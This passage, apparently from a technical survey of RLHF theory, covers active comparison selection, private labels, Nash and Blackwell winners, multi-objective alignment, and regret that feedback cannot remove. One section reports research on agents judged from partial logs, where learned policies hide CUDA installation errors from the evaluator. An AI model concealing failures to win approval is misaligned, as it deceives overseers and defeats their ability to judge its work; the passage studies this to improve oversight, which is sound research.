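For a fixed total number of comparisons, the loss is smallest when n₁ and n₂ are in the ratio of the square roots of their coefficients in the loss, 1 to 0.2. Collecting five times as many comparisons for the first feature as for the second makes the loss 31% lower than an equal split would. But the best allocation depends on the optimal policy, which the learner is still trying to find, so the learner has to revise the allocation as data arrive.

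*PILAF* (2025) derives a practical rule for sampling pairs from a theoretical analysis of this kind of problem. The experiments used an existing reward model, Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, in place of human annotators. The system collected new comparisons after each pass through the training data in one setting and after every training step in another. In both, the method produced policies with higher reward and a smaller divergence from the reference policy than the other sampling methods. Combined with repeated rounds of DPO, it reduced annotation and computing costs by over 40%. Because a single reward model produced all the labels, the experiments provide little evidence about how the method performs with annotators who disagree with each other or change their minds.

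Information-directed sampling, introduced earlier for partial monitoring, can also choose what to ask. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, adapt it to trajectories of H steps. In each episode, the learner chooses the policy that maximizes

expected reward + (λ/2) × information about the environment,

where λ sets the value of information. A person then compares a trajectory from this policy with one from a fixed baseline policy. With S states and A actions, regret is of order H² sqrt(SAT), up to logarithms, on average over environments drawn from the learner's prior.

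This rate is slower than ln T because Qi and colleagues measure regret in reward without a penalty. Like the greedy bound, their bound omits the baseline's trajectories. It has no explicit factor for saturation, but it assumes that the learner's beliefs converge to the truth and allows an initial period of unspecified length, in which saturation could matter a great deal. Their information term also includes rewards that the learner never sees, so it can exceed the information that a comparison will provide.

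Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report much larger savings in labels in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Their system updates both the reward model and the language model as comparisons arrive. It uses a neural network to represent uncertainty about the reward, chooses comparisons for the information they provide, and adds a small positive amount to each training signal. With Gemma language models, it used fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000.

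Better queries probably account for only part of this tenfold gain, because the systems compared also differ in how they train and whether they collect data as they learn. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that a million online labels would match a billion offline labels, a thousandfold gain. This would require the number of offline labels needed to grow roughly as the square of the number of online labels, far beyond the measured range. None of the regret bounds above predicts this growth.

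### The cost of private labels

A preference can reveal something sensitive, such as a person's politics or health. Under local differential privacy, each person randomizes her preference label before the learner sees it. At privacy level ε, changing the true label can change the probability of any reported label by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The standard method is randomized response, in which each person reports her true label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite label otherwise.

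Like an annotator's random mistakes in a dueling bandit, randomized response multiplies every margin by a constant, here

m = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1),

which makes the errors in estimated rewards 1/m times as large. Under the KL-regularized objective the loss is quadratic in these errors, so Wu, Thareja and colleagues obtain the same logarithmic regret bound as before, multiplied by 1/m². Equivalently, n private labels are worth about m²n ordinary ones. For plain reward without a penalty, earlier bounds for fixed datasets grow only by a factor of 1/m, but they shrink more slowly as n grows.

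Wu, Thareja and colleagues also prove a lower bound for fixed datasets. For strong privacy and large n, no method can make the loss shrink faster than order 1/((e^ε − 1)²n), which matches the dependence on ε and n in their upper bound. They have no matching lower bound for online learning. Their online algorithm is computationally intractable for large classes of reward functions, so they tested only the offline version.

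In the experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, on 38,821 comparisons from a public dataset of helpful answers. They first fine-tuned it on preferred answers, which gave a starting model with a win rate of 0.538 on held-out data. They then trained a reward model on randomized labels and optimized the policy against it.

| Privacy level ε | Chance of reporting the true label | Multiplier on the regret bound | Equivalent number of ordinary labels | Win rate |
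|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 401 | 97 | 0.530 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 17 | 2,300 | 0.554 |
| 2.0 | 88% | 1.7 | 22,500 | 0.607 |

The win rates rise as privacy weakens, as the theory predicts. But the test set has 2,313 comparisons, so chance can easily move a win rate by 0.01. The results for ε = 0.1 and 0.5 are therefore hard to distinguish from the starting model's. DPO without privacy reached 0.704, but that gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of privacy, because DPO is a different training method and Wu, Thareja and colleagues don't report a win rate for their own method with the original labels.

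## Preferences with several criteria or no consistent ranking

The guarantees for RLHF so far assume that a single reward function underlies every comparison, but sometimes no such function exists. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. A reward function that reproduced these choices would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

Such a cycle can arise even if every person is consistent. Suppose a fifth of people rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, a fifth rank them B, C, A, a fifth rank them C, A, B, and the remaining two fifths choose at random. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, so A beats B 40% + 20% = 60% of the time. B beats C and C beats A equally often.

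If each pair appears equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same reward. With a finite sample, one answer will come out slightly ahead by chance. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward then always gives that answer, although people prefer one of the other two to it 60% of the time. A policy that picks each answer a third of the time avoids this. It wins against A with probability (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.6)/3 = 0.5, and by symmetry it does equally well against B and C.

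### The von Neumann winner

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, call such a mixture a von Neumann winner. As before, P(a, b) is the probability that a beats b. A von Neumann winner is a list of probabilities w over the options such that

Σ_a w(a) P(a, b) ≥ 1/2 for every option b.

A von Neumann winner always exists. Consider a game in which two players each choose probabilities over the options, and a person compares one draw from each to decide who wins. A player who could see the other's probabilities could copy them and win half the time. By the minimax theorem, a player can guarantee the same win rate without seeing them. Some choice of probabilities therefore wins at least half the time against any other, and that choice is a von Neumann winner.

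If one option beats every other, it is the only von Neumann winner. Duplicates don't affect the von Neumann winner, but they can change which option has the highest average win rate. Suppose we add an exact copy of C to the cycle. B now beats two options instead of one, so its average win rate rises to 53%, above C's 50% and A's 47%. The von Neumann winner still picks A and B a third of the time each, and splits the remaining third between C and its copy.

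A von Neumann winner still leaves some people unhappy, because each answer the mixture produces loses to some other answer 60% of the time. The guarantee also covers only how often people prefer an answer, not how strongly they prefer it.

### A learner that plays against itself

A no-regret learner can find a von Neumann winner by playing against itself. Let x_t be the learner's probabilities in round t, and let P(x_t, b) be the probability that a draw from x_t beats b. Give each option b the loss

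ℓ_t(b) = P(x_t, b),

which is the probability that b loses to the learner's current mixture. Two independent draws from x_t are equally likely to win, so the learner's expected loss is exactly 1/2 in every round. The total loss of a fixed option b is T·P(x̄, b), where x̄ is the average of x_1, ..., x_T. Regret is therefore

R(T) = T/2 − T · min over b of P(x̄, b),

and rearranging gives

min over b of P(x̄, b) = 1/2 − R(T)/T.

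The average mixture thus falls short of a von Neumann winner by exactly the learner's average regret. With three options and 10,000 rounds, Hartline's full-information bound on average regret is 0.021, so the average mixture beats each option at least 47.9% of the time.

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion by starting with two learners. They show that if both start with the same probabilities, the symmetry of the game gives them the same losses in every round, so they stay identical and one is redundant. This matters for language models, because keeping two large models loaded takes a lot of memory and training them against each other is often unstable.

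The guarantee applies to the average mixture, not the last one. In the cycle, a regret-matching learner that starts with A moves to C, which beats A, then towards B, which beats C, and then back towards A. If a developer stops training at an arbitrary point and deploys the latest policy, people may prefer another answer to the policy's answer 60% of the time. To use the average, she can keep earlier versions of the policy and pick one at random for each prompt.

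The proof also assumes that the learner is given the rate at which each option would beat its current mixture. If it receives only one comparison per round, it can use the two bandit learners from the dueling-bandit section. When the preference table is fixed, average dueling regret is how much the strongest rival's win rate against a random past pick exceeds 1/2. With ten options and a million rounds, this excess is at most 0.013 under Saha and Gaillard's bound.

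Dudík and colleagues run two learners in this way for problems where each round starts with a context, such as a user's query. Each option is then a policy, and the von Neumann winner is a mixture of policies that beats each policy at least half the time on average over contexts. It may still lose on particular kinds of query. Regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, but time and memory grow in proportion to the number itself, which is impractical for large classes. Two of their other algorithms need time and memory that grow only logarithmically, provided that the learner has access to a routine that solves classification problems over the policies.

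### Nash learning for language models

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos and colleagues (2023) brought this approach to language models. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which predicts how often people prefer one answer to another. They also penalize policies for moving away from the reference policy, and prove that the penalized game has exactly one equilibrium. This equilibrium may lose more than half of its comparisons to a policy further from the reference policy, because that policy incurs a larger penalty.

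Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of itself and the initial policy. They prove that the final policy converges to the equilibrium, so there is no need to average the policies from different training steps. The proof covers only policies that store a separate probability for every answer. They also tested neural versions on text summarization.

Swamy and colleagues' practical method, self-play preference optimization, samples several outputs from the current policy and has a person or preference model compare them in pairs. Each output's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximize this reward. Unlike a reward model's score, this reward changes as the policy changes, because the output is compared with different outputs. In simulated control tasks with cyclic preferences, the method consistently found the right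 mixture of choices, while training with a reward model always produced a policy that made a single choice.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies policies with adjustable parameters, which are closer to real language models. It proves that the last policy of a simple self-play method converges with high probability, but the analysis also suggests the method may be unstable. To address this, the paper uses a proximal point method, which solves a series of easier games, each with a penalty for moving away from the result of the previous one.

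### Regret with a penalty and cyclic preferences

The number of possible answers is too large for a separate win rate for every pair, so a useful regret bound needs a model of preferences that is compact but still allows cycles. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, describe each answer a by a list φ(a) of d known features and assume, in the logistic case, that

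P(a, b) = s(φ(a)·Θφ(b)),

where Θ is an unknown d × d matrix with Θ(j, i) = −Θ(i, j). Swapping a and b reverses the sign inside s, so the two win probabilities add up to 1. Two features are enough to represent the cycle. Place A, B and C evenly around a circle, and make φ(a)·Θφ(b) equal to 0.47 times the sine of the angle from a to b. The angle is 120 degrees from A to B, from B to C and from C to A, so each of these pairs has a win rate of 60%.

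Lee, Hong and colleagues measure a policy by its gap X, the amount by which the best rival can push its penalized win rate below 1/2. They show that when the learner plays the equilibrium for its current estimate of Θ, the gap is at most of order eta times the *squared* error of the estimate. The main steps are as follows:

1. Every estimate of Θ with the required antisymmetry correctly predicts that a policy beats itself half the time. An error of size E therefore matters only to the extent that the best rival differs from the policy. If D is the distance between them, X is at most of order E·D.
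2. The penalty is strongly convex, so a best rival at distance D must do better than a copy of the policy by at least order D²/eta. Hence D² is at most of order eta·X.
3. Combining the two, X is at most of order E·sqrt(eta·X), so X is at most of order eta·E².

This argument needs only strong convexity, so it also covers penalties other than Kullback-Leibler. The earlier proof of logarithmic regret with a reward model used the exact formula for the optimal policy under a Kullback-Leibler penalty.

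In their greedy algorithm, the first answer comes from the equilibrium policy and the second from a fixed exploration policy. Regret is at most of order

eta·d⁴(ln T)²/C or d² ln T · sqrt(T/C),

whichever is smaller. The coverage constant C measures how well the exploration policy's answers cover every direction of the features, and it can't exceed 1/d. An earlier analysis of greedy sampling by Wu, Yang and colleagues needs no such constant but has a factor of e^(9·eta), which is about 8,100 for eta = 1 and 3.5 × 10¹⁹ for eta = 5.

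For d = 10, C = 1/10 and eta = 1, and ignoring constants, the new bounds are still about 19 million and 4.4 million after a million rounds, so neither guarantees anything yet. A second algorithm explores for a while and then commits to one policy. When Θ has low rank, as in the cycle, its bound is of order sqrt(eta·T)/C², or about 100,000 in the same example.

Regret here includes only the first answer, as in the earlier analysis of greedy sampling, so the greedy bound doesn't apply if users see both answers. The algorithm that explores first doesn't have this problem because it draws both answers from the same policy in every round.

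### Several criteria and the Blackwell winner

An overall verdict can hide a conflict between criteria. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two driving policies, a comfortable one (A) and a fast one (B), where 60% of people prefer A overall. Under the averaging used so far, an even mixture of the two should beat A only 45% of the time. But a majority prefers the mixture to both A and B, because it does acceptably well on comfort and speed.

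This can happen if people judge a policy as a whole, or if the mixture switches between A and B during a single drive, which creates a drive that neither policy would produce. It can't happen if each person compares one complete output from each policy, because a mixture's win rate is then an average by definition.

Bhatia and colleagues therefore ask people to compare policies on each criterion separately. With k criteria, a policy π has k win rates against a rival π′, which form a score vector P(π, π′). The designer chooses a target set S of acceptable score vectors. For example, S might require a win rate of at least 40% on both comfort and speed. The Blackwell winner is the policy π that minimizes

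max over π′ of the distance from P(π, π′) to S.

With a single criterion and a target of at least 1/2, this is the von Neumann winner.

The name comes from Blackwell's target sets, but the guarantee is stronger than approachability. An approachability strategy reacts to an opponent over many rounds and controls only the average payoff. A developer who releases a single policy needs it to do well against every rival without reacting to them. Bhatia and colleagues call a target set achievable if a single policy's scores lie in it against every rival.

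They prove with a small example that a target can be approachable but not achievable. Option 1 always beats option 2 on the first criterion and always loses to it on the second. The target is a win rate of at least 1/2 on both. A learner who knows the rival's mixture can copy it and score exactly 1/2 on both criteria, so by Blackwell's theorem the target is approachable. Now suppose the learner has to commit to playing option 1 with probability p:

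| Rival | Win rate on criterion 1 | Win rate on criterion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | p/2 | 1 − p/2 |
| Option 2 | 1/2 + p/2 | 1/2 − p/2 |

Reaching 1/2 on criterion 1 against option 1 requires p = 1, and reaching 1/2 on criterion 2 against option 2 requires p = 0, so no p does both. If distance means the largest shortfall on any criterion, the Blackwell winner is p = 1/2, which falls short by at most 0.25. Weighting the criteria can't single out this mixture, because unequal weights favour one of the two options and equal weights make every mixture a winner.

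The Blackwell winner solves a convex optimization problem, and developers can estimate it from comparisons. With d options, k criteria and n randomly chosen comparisons, Bhatia and colleagues show that the estimate's excess distance to the target is at most of order sqrt(d²k/n), up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate for a broad class of target sets.

The researchers tested the idea with simulated driving. In the first phase, 50 people recruited online compared all ten pairs of five policies, A to E, on five criteria: aggressiveness, predictability, speed, conservativeness and collision risk. They also said which policy they would rather ride with. Policy C won the overall comparison and won under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried.

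The researchers chose two target sets before collecting the data, and each set gave a different Blackwell winner. Each winner was a mixture that drew a new base policy every 18 time steps. In the second phase, 41 participants compared each mixture with each of the original five policies, once per pair. One mixture used E 65% of the time and C 31%, and 66% of participants preferred it to C (one-sided p = 0.03). But 71% preferred C to the other mixture.

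This is weak evidence for the method. The hypothesis was that at least one of the mixtures would beat C, so it had two chances to succeed, and a standard correction for this doubles the p-value to about 0.06. The two mixtures also had opposite results, which shows that the outcome depends heavily on the target set. Bhatia and colleagues leave open how to choose a good target set automatically.

### RLHF by projection onto a target set

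Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use target sets to train language models on several objectives, such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. They assume that comparisons on each objective follow a Bradley-Terry model with its own reward r_i, so there are no cycles within an objective. A policy's score on objective i is its expected reward r_i minus the usual Kullback-Leibler penalty. The target contains every vector z of nonnegative scores with

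(Σ_i α_i z_i^p)^(1/p) ≥ c,

where the weights α_i add up to 1 and p is at most 1. With p = 1 the left-hand side is a weighted average. Lower values of p give more influence to the worst scores, and in the limit p = −∞ every score must be at least c.

The aim is a policy whose score vector is as close as possible to the target. Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Find the point of the target closest to the average score vector so far.
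2. Use the direction from the average to that point as weights on the objectives.
3. Find the policy that maximizes the weighted sum of rewards, minus the penalty.
4. Estimate this policy's scores and add them to the average.

After T rounds, the algorithm returns an even mixture of all T policies. Suppose one policy scores 1 on harmlessness and 0 on helpfulness, another scores 0 and 1, and the target requires at least 0.5 on both. If the algorithm starts with the first policy, the closest point in the target is (1, 0.5), so it puts all the weight on helpfulness. It then chooses the second policy, which brings the average to (0.5, 0.5). This meets the target because the target constrains only averages, but each answer comes from a policy that scores 0 on one objective, so no answer is both harmless and helpful.

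If the developer has already trained an optimal policy π_i for each objective, step 3 requires no further training, even when the weights change. This is because, when the weights d_i add up to 1, the formula for the optimal policy implies that the best policy for the weighted sum is proportional to the product of the π_i, each raised to the power d_i.

With a fixed dataset of M comparisons per objective, the excess distance to the target is at most of order 1/sqrt(M) + 1/sqrt(T), multiplied by factors that depend partly on how well the data cover the features. When the algorithm collects comparisons as it runs, the bound is of order 1/sqrt(T), which corresponds to total regret of order sqrt(T). The factors in front are polynomial in e^eta and in e raised to the largest possible reward, so they can be very large when the penalty is weak. The theory also assumes that rewards are linear in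 known features.

The same method can serve several groups that weigh the objectives differently, each with its own target set. The developer can aim for the intersection of all the sets, which Xiong and Singh call consensus, or minimize a combination of the squared distances to them. The consensus bound keeps the 1/sqrt(T) rate. For the combination, the rate is T^(−1/(2q)), where a higher q gives more weight to the worst-off group. With q = 2, halving the excess distance takes 16 times as many rounds.

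Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, pursue a related aim without a target set. They prove an impossibility result for aligning a model to diverse preferences with a single reward, then learn several reward models and maximize the lowest expected reward among them. *MPO* (2025) shows that this generalizes maximizing a weighted sum, with the weights always shifting to give the policy its lowest score. Xiong and Singh prove that their method with p = −∞ comes close to the same goal if the developer sets c near the highest achievable minimum. With two objectives, an error of 0.1 in c lowers the minimum by at most about 0.24.

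Both methods need scores that are comparable across objectives or groups. Comparisons determine each Bradley-Terry reward only up to a constant, and adding 1 to one group's rewards can change which group is worst off. Xiong and Singh therefore assume that every reward has the same known average under a baseline policy. The group with the minimum is then the one that has gained least relative to the baseline.

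In their experiments, they fine-tuned the language model LLaMA2-7B and scored its answers with existing reward models. They compared the two methods on two pairs of objectives, where a higher minimum score is better.

| Objectives | Scores with projection | Scores with max-min |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, humour | 1.097, 1.297 | 1.530, 1.146 |
| Harmlessness, helpfulness | 0.034, 0.497 | −0.135, 0.393 |

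Max-min did better on the first pair by Xiong and Singh's own criterion (1.146 against 1.097), although they describe their results as better. In their tests with two groups, projection came closer to the target than a variant of max-min in seven of ten cases. These experiments used seven rounds and averaged the directions instead of the scores, so the proven bounds don't cover them.

### How far approachability applies to RLHF

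Paxton presents multi-objective RLHF as an application of approachability and describes the connection as exact for formulations with vector payoffs, but this account merges two methods. It attributes the MaxMin-RLHF framework to both Chakraborty and Xiong, whereas Xiong and Singh present a separate method and compare it with max-min. Paxton also describes the target set as the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no objective can improve without another getting worse. Xiong and Singh's target is instead a convex set of sufficiently good scores, and the max-min objective has no target set.

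"Exact" is also too strong for the projection method. Xiong and Singh say they were inspired by earlier work on reinforcement learning with approachability, and steps 1 and 2 are Blackwell's. But their method has no opponent. The true rewards are fixed, so a policy's scores depend only on the policy, and the rounds are a way to solve an optimization problem. Blackwell's theorem is most useful when payoffs also depend on an opponent's moves. Self-play is closer to that setting because the learner's opponent keeps changing. The guarantee for self-play also rests on no-regret learning, which Abernethy and colleagues proved equivalent to approachability.

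Paxton also makes clear that widely used RLHF pipelines resemble approachability algorithms in structure but are not examples of them. Standard RLHF maximizes a single learned reward, so it has neither a vector payoff nor a target set. Paxton adds that the classical theorem assumes a convex target set and exact best responses, whereas real systems train a non-convex neural policy with an approximate value function.

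The lack of exact best responses is probably a more serious obstacle than the lack of convexity. A developer can restore convexity by keeping several policies and picking one at random for each prompt. This averages the policies' behaviour, which averaging the parameters of neural networks generally does not do. No similar method ensures that training finds the best policy for a given set of weights. The earlier bound for a learner that makes occasional mistakes helps only if the mistakes become rarer over time, and nobody has shown that they do when large language models are trained.

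## Regret that more feedback cannot remove

More feedback lowers regret when it helps the learner tell apart the goals that people might have. When two goals would lead people to give exactly the same feedback, no amount of it can reveal which goal is the real one, and regret keeps growing in proportion to T.

### Two worlds with the same feedback

Suppose a learner chooses between actions A and B. In one world A is better by D per round, and in the other B is better by D. Whatever the learner does, each signal has the same probability in both worlds.

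The learner's first choice can't depend on the world, because it hasn't seen anything yet. The first signal then has the same distribution in both worlds, so the second choice does too, and so on. If the learner plays A in round t with probability p_t in one world, it does the same in the other. Its expected regret in that round is D(1 − p_t) where A is better and D·p_t where B is better. These add up to D. Over T rounds the two regrets add up to DT, so at least one of them is at least

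DT/2.

With D = 0.4 and T = 1,000, the bound is 200. A learner that tosses a fair coin every round has a regret of exactly 200 in both worlds, so the bound can't be improved.

A compromise action can reduce the regret. If a third action is worse than the best action by 0.1 in both worlds, a learner that always takes it has a regret of only 100. In general, D in the formula is the smallest total any action gets when its regrets in the two worlds are added. This total is 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for the compromise, so adding the compromise lowers D from 0.4 to 0.2.

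Prior knowledge can lower the average regret but doesn't stop it from growing. If the learner knows that A is better with probability 0.9, it can always play A. Its average regret after 1,000 rounds is 40, but its regret is 400 if A is actually worse.

In Blackwell's terms, the table for this channel has two identical rows, one for each world. Someone with no information could produce the same signals by drawing them from that common row, so on this question the channel is a garbling of no information. By Blackwell's theorem, it can't improve any decision that depends only on which of the two worlds is real. More signals don't help, because the table for a thousand signals also has identical rows. The same channel may be very informative about other questions. Pairs of worlds like this also make some partial monitoring games hopeless.

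More feedback helps if the feedback differs even slightly between the two worlds. If A beats B 50% of the time in one world and 51% in the other, the learner can tell them apart after some tens of thousands of comparisons. If v is the total variation distance between the distributions of everything the learner sees over T rounds in the two worlds, the bound becomes (1 − v)DT/2. The distance v stays at 0 when the feedback is identical, but approaches 1 as T grows if the learner keeps observing any fixed difference.

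To escape the bound, the learner needs a signal whose distribution differs between the worlds or an assumption that rules one of them out. In the first section, A won two-thirds of the time in both worlds, and assuming the Bradley-Terry model ruled one of them out. In the cases below, that assumption fails or isn't enough.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An evaluator who judges an AI agent's work often sees a log or a summary instead of everything the agent did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what such judgements can reveal, even with unlimited data. They assume a single evaluator with a fixed goal, which gives each state of the environment a reward. The return G(τ) of a trajectory τ is the total reward of its states, possibly discounted over time. The evaluator sees only an observation o, and believes that the trajectory behind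 it was τ with probability b(τ | o). She judges o by its expected return,

V(o) = Σ_τ b(τ | o) G(τ),

and prefers o to o′ with probability s(B(V(o) − V(o′))), as in the Bradley-Terry model.

With enough comparisons, the learner can work out V up to a constant. If the evaluator sees everything, V is the same as G, so the comparisons determine the best policy. If she doesn't, the learner has to work back from V to G, and several return functions may lead to the same V. Lang and colleagues prove that, even if the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly, a return function fits all the feedback if and only if it equals

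G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions:

1. Some assignment of rewards to states has G′ as its return.
2. After every possible observation, the evaluator's expected value of G′ is zero.

The functions that meet both conditions form a linear subspace, because their sums and multiples meet the conditions too. Lang and colleagues call this subspace the ambiguity. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the feedback determines the return up to a constant. If it contains any other function, it also contains arbitrarily large multiples of that function, so the regret from acting on the wrong return can be arbitrarily high unless something else limits the rewards.

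The ambiguity remains in one of their examples. An agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. It can install CUDA normally or with an option that hides error messages, and a successful installation leaves the same log either way. The comparisons therefore determine only the average value of these two outcomes, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. If she thinks they are equally likely, a goal that gives 1 to a normal success and 0 to a success with the option on leads to the same feedback as the reverse goal. If installations always succeed, these two goals give two worlds with D = 1, and every learner has a regret of at least T/2 in one of them.

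In another example, the evaluator's view is also incomplete, but no ambiguity remains. An agent installs Python and then the NumPy library. By default, the log doesn't mention NumPy if its installation succeeds, so the evaluator can't tell a successful installation from no attempt. Only one change to the returns would leave her judgements the same, and it fails condition 1 because no assignment of rewards to states can produce it.

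As a simpler case, suppose a job has two parts, and its return is the reward for the first part plus the reward for the second. The evaluator can see whether the agent did the second part only when the first part fails. Suppose we raise the return of a job with both parts done and lower the return of a job with only the first part done. With the right amounts, this wouldn't change her judgements of jobs where the first part succeeded. But the reward for the second part doesn't depend on whether the first succeeded, so the change would also alter her judgements of jobs where the first part failed. Comparisons between those jobs therefore reveal what the second part is worth.

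Lang and colleagues tested two settings each of the NumPy and CUDA examples, giving the learner a simulated evaluator's exact choice probabilities. Standard RLHF, which assumes that the evaluator sees everything, learned a suboptimal policy in all four settings. A learner that modelled what the evaluator sees found the best policy in three. It succeeded in both NumPy settings because the feedback there determines the return. Lang and colleagues attribute its success in one CUDA setting to luck. In the other CUDA setting, its policy hid the errors, as standard RLHF's did.

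The experiments gave the learner the evaluator's true beliefs, which nobody knows exactly in practice. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause proportionally small errors in the inferred return, although the proportionality factor can be large if the beliefs come close to leaving an ambiguity. When ambiguity remains, modelling the evaluator's view can do harm. In one of their examples, some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does.

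A developer can also change the feedback. Lang and colleagues mention the option of combining cheap judgements based on a partial view with expensive ones based on a full view. If the evaluator sees everything in even 1% of the CUDA comparisons, the two goals no longer produce the same feedback. The learner can then find out which goal is right, though it may need many comparisons.

### People who disagree

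The evaluator in that analysis has a single goal. When people have different goals, comparisons can mislead even if everyone sees everything. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer to a long one by 0.1, and 40% prefer the long one by 1. The long answer is better on average by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34, although most people prefer the short one.

If each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with her own utilities and a developer pools the choices, the winning answer depends on the sharpness, and it changes at a sharpness of about 16. With a sharpness of 50, nearly everyone picks the answer she prefers, even if the preference is slight, and the short answer wins about 60% of the time. With a sharpness of 10, the people who slightly prefer the short answer pick it only 73% of the time, and the long answer wins about 56% of all comparisons. The winner changes because an answer's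 chance of winning rises almost linearly with the utility gap at low sharpness, so the average win rate reflects the average gap, while the size of a gap hardly matters at high sharpness.

The problem remains even if the learner knows the sharpness. Suppose that in another population 59.3% of people prefer the short answer by 1 and 40.7% prefer the long one by 0.1. With a sharpness of 50, the short answer wins as often as in the first population, but now it is better on average, by about 0.55. If each person makes only one comparison, the two populations produce the same feedback, so every learner loses at least about 0.21 per round in one of them.

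Asking each person about the same pair many times could separate the two populations. People with a slight preference would pick the answer they like less about once in 150 times, and people with a strong preference almost never would. This works only if people judge the pair afresh each time instead of repeating their earlier choice.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) derives general bounds on this kind of loss. It assumes each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. This ratio is taken for the worst possible population, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

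If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

F = (B/2)(1 + e^(−B))/(1 − e^(−B))

when there are many possible answers. F is about 1.08 for B = 1, 2.3 for B = 4.6, 5 for B = 10 and 25 for B = 50. At B = 4.6, a person who compares the best possible answer with the worst picks the worst 1% of the time.

The proof uses a large set of answers in which one is better than the rest. In an example with B = 4.6, 18.7% of people have a utility of 1 for this special answer and 0 for every other answer. The remaining 81.3% have a utility of 0 for the special answer and 0.1 for every other answer. Each answer then beats each other answer 50% of the time, so the learner can only guess which one is special. The special answer has an average utility of 0.187, about 2.3 times the average of 0.081 for each of the others.

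High distortion doesn't always mean high regret, because distortion is a ratio. In this population, a learner that guesses among many answers loses about 0.106 per round. Lowering the majority's utility below 0.1, while adjusting the minority's size to keep the win rates at 50%, brings the ratio closer to F but reduces the loss per round.

Nash learning, which looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against every permitted rival, has a distortion of exactly F. The upper bound follows from a linear limit on the logistic curve. For utilities between 0 and 1, a person prefers a to b with probability at most

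1/2 + B(u(a)/4 − k·u(b)), where k = (s(B) − 1/2)/B.

Draw a from the Nash policy and b from the permitted policy with the highest average utility, and average over people and answers. The Nash policy wins at least half of these comparisons, so the average of the term in brackets can't be negative. The Nash policy's average utility is therefore at least 4k times the other policy's, and 1/(4k) equals F.

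RLHF has weaker guarantees. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this setting because both methods produce the same policy. The table gives the bounds for large B.

| Method | No limit on distance from the reference policy | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | between about B and order B² | at least exponential in B |
| Nash learning | about B/2 | about B/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | about B/2 | about B/2 |

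For the case where each person makes several comparisons, Gölz and colleagues prove the lower bound only for methods that give little probability to an answer that loses to every other answer. A method that used the patterns in each person's choices might do better.

The exponential bound for RLHF comes from an example with three answers and B = 10. Nearly everyone has a utility of 1 for c, 0.1 for a and 0 for b, but 0.02% of people have a utility of 1 for b and 0 for a and c. As a result, b wins about once in 4,100 comparisons with c, and a about once in 4,500. If c appears in the data about 22,000 times as often as a or b, these rare wins determine the fitted rewards, and b gets a higher reward than a. If the reference policy also almost never produces c, and the developer limits how far the new policy can move from it, RLHF has to choose mainly between a and b. The new policy then puts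 nearly all its probability on b, although the average utility of b is 0.0002, about 500 times lower than the 0.1 for a.

This example requires comparison data that are very different from the reference policy's answers. When the pairs come from the reference policy, Gölz and colleagues' strongest lower bound on the distortion of RLHF is about B. But if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily high for any B. They point out that this is a concern for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' choices between language models, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often.

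### Different answers for different groups

All these bounds assume that everyone gets answers from the same policy. If the system could tell who prefers the short answer and who prefers the long one, it could give each group the answer it prefers, and nobody would lose anything. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) studies systems that know something about their users, for instance from account settings. The developer lists groups in advance, and a person may belong to several. This overlap creates the difficulty, because each person gets answers from only one policy, and training a separate policy for every combination of groups would leave very little data for each.

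Their algorithm learns from one comparison per person. As the number of comparisons grows, its distortion falls to at most F for every group at once, measured against the best single policy for each group. The amount of data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group.

The explicit bound shows how much data this can take. Suppose there are four answers, ten groups and a million comparisons, and the policy may move as far from a uniform reference policy as it likes. For a group with 10% of the population, the algorithm guarantees with 95% confidence that no fixed policy beats the learned one in more than about 58% of comparisons. This assumes one answer in each pair comes from the current policy. If the pairs are chosen uniformly at random, the figure is about 61%.

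Brodkey and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on F in the worst case, because group membership may reveal nothing about preferences. When members of a group do agree, the guarantee is much better. Let ρ be the average utility the group's members would gain if each got her own favourite answer instead of answers from the best single policy. Once there are enough comparisons, the group's average utility falls short of its benchmark by at most

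(F − 1)ρ.

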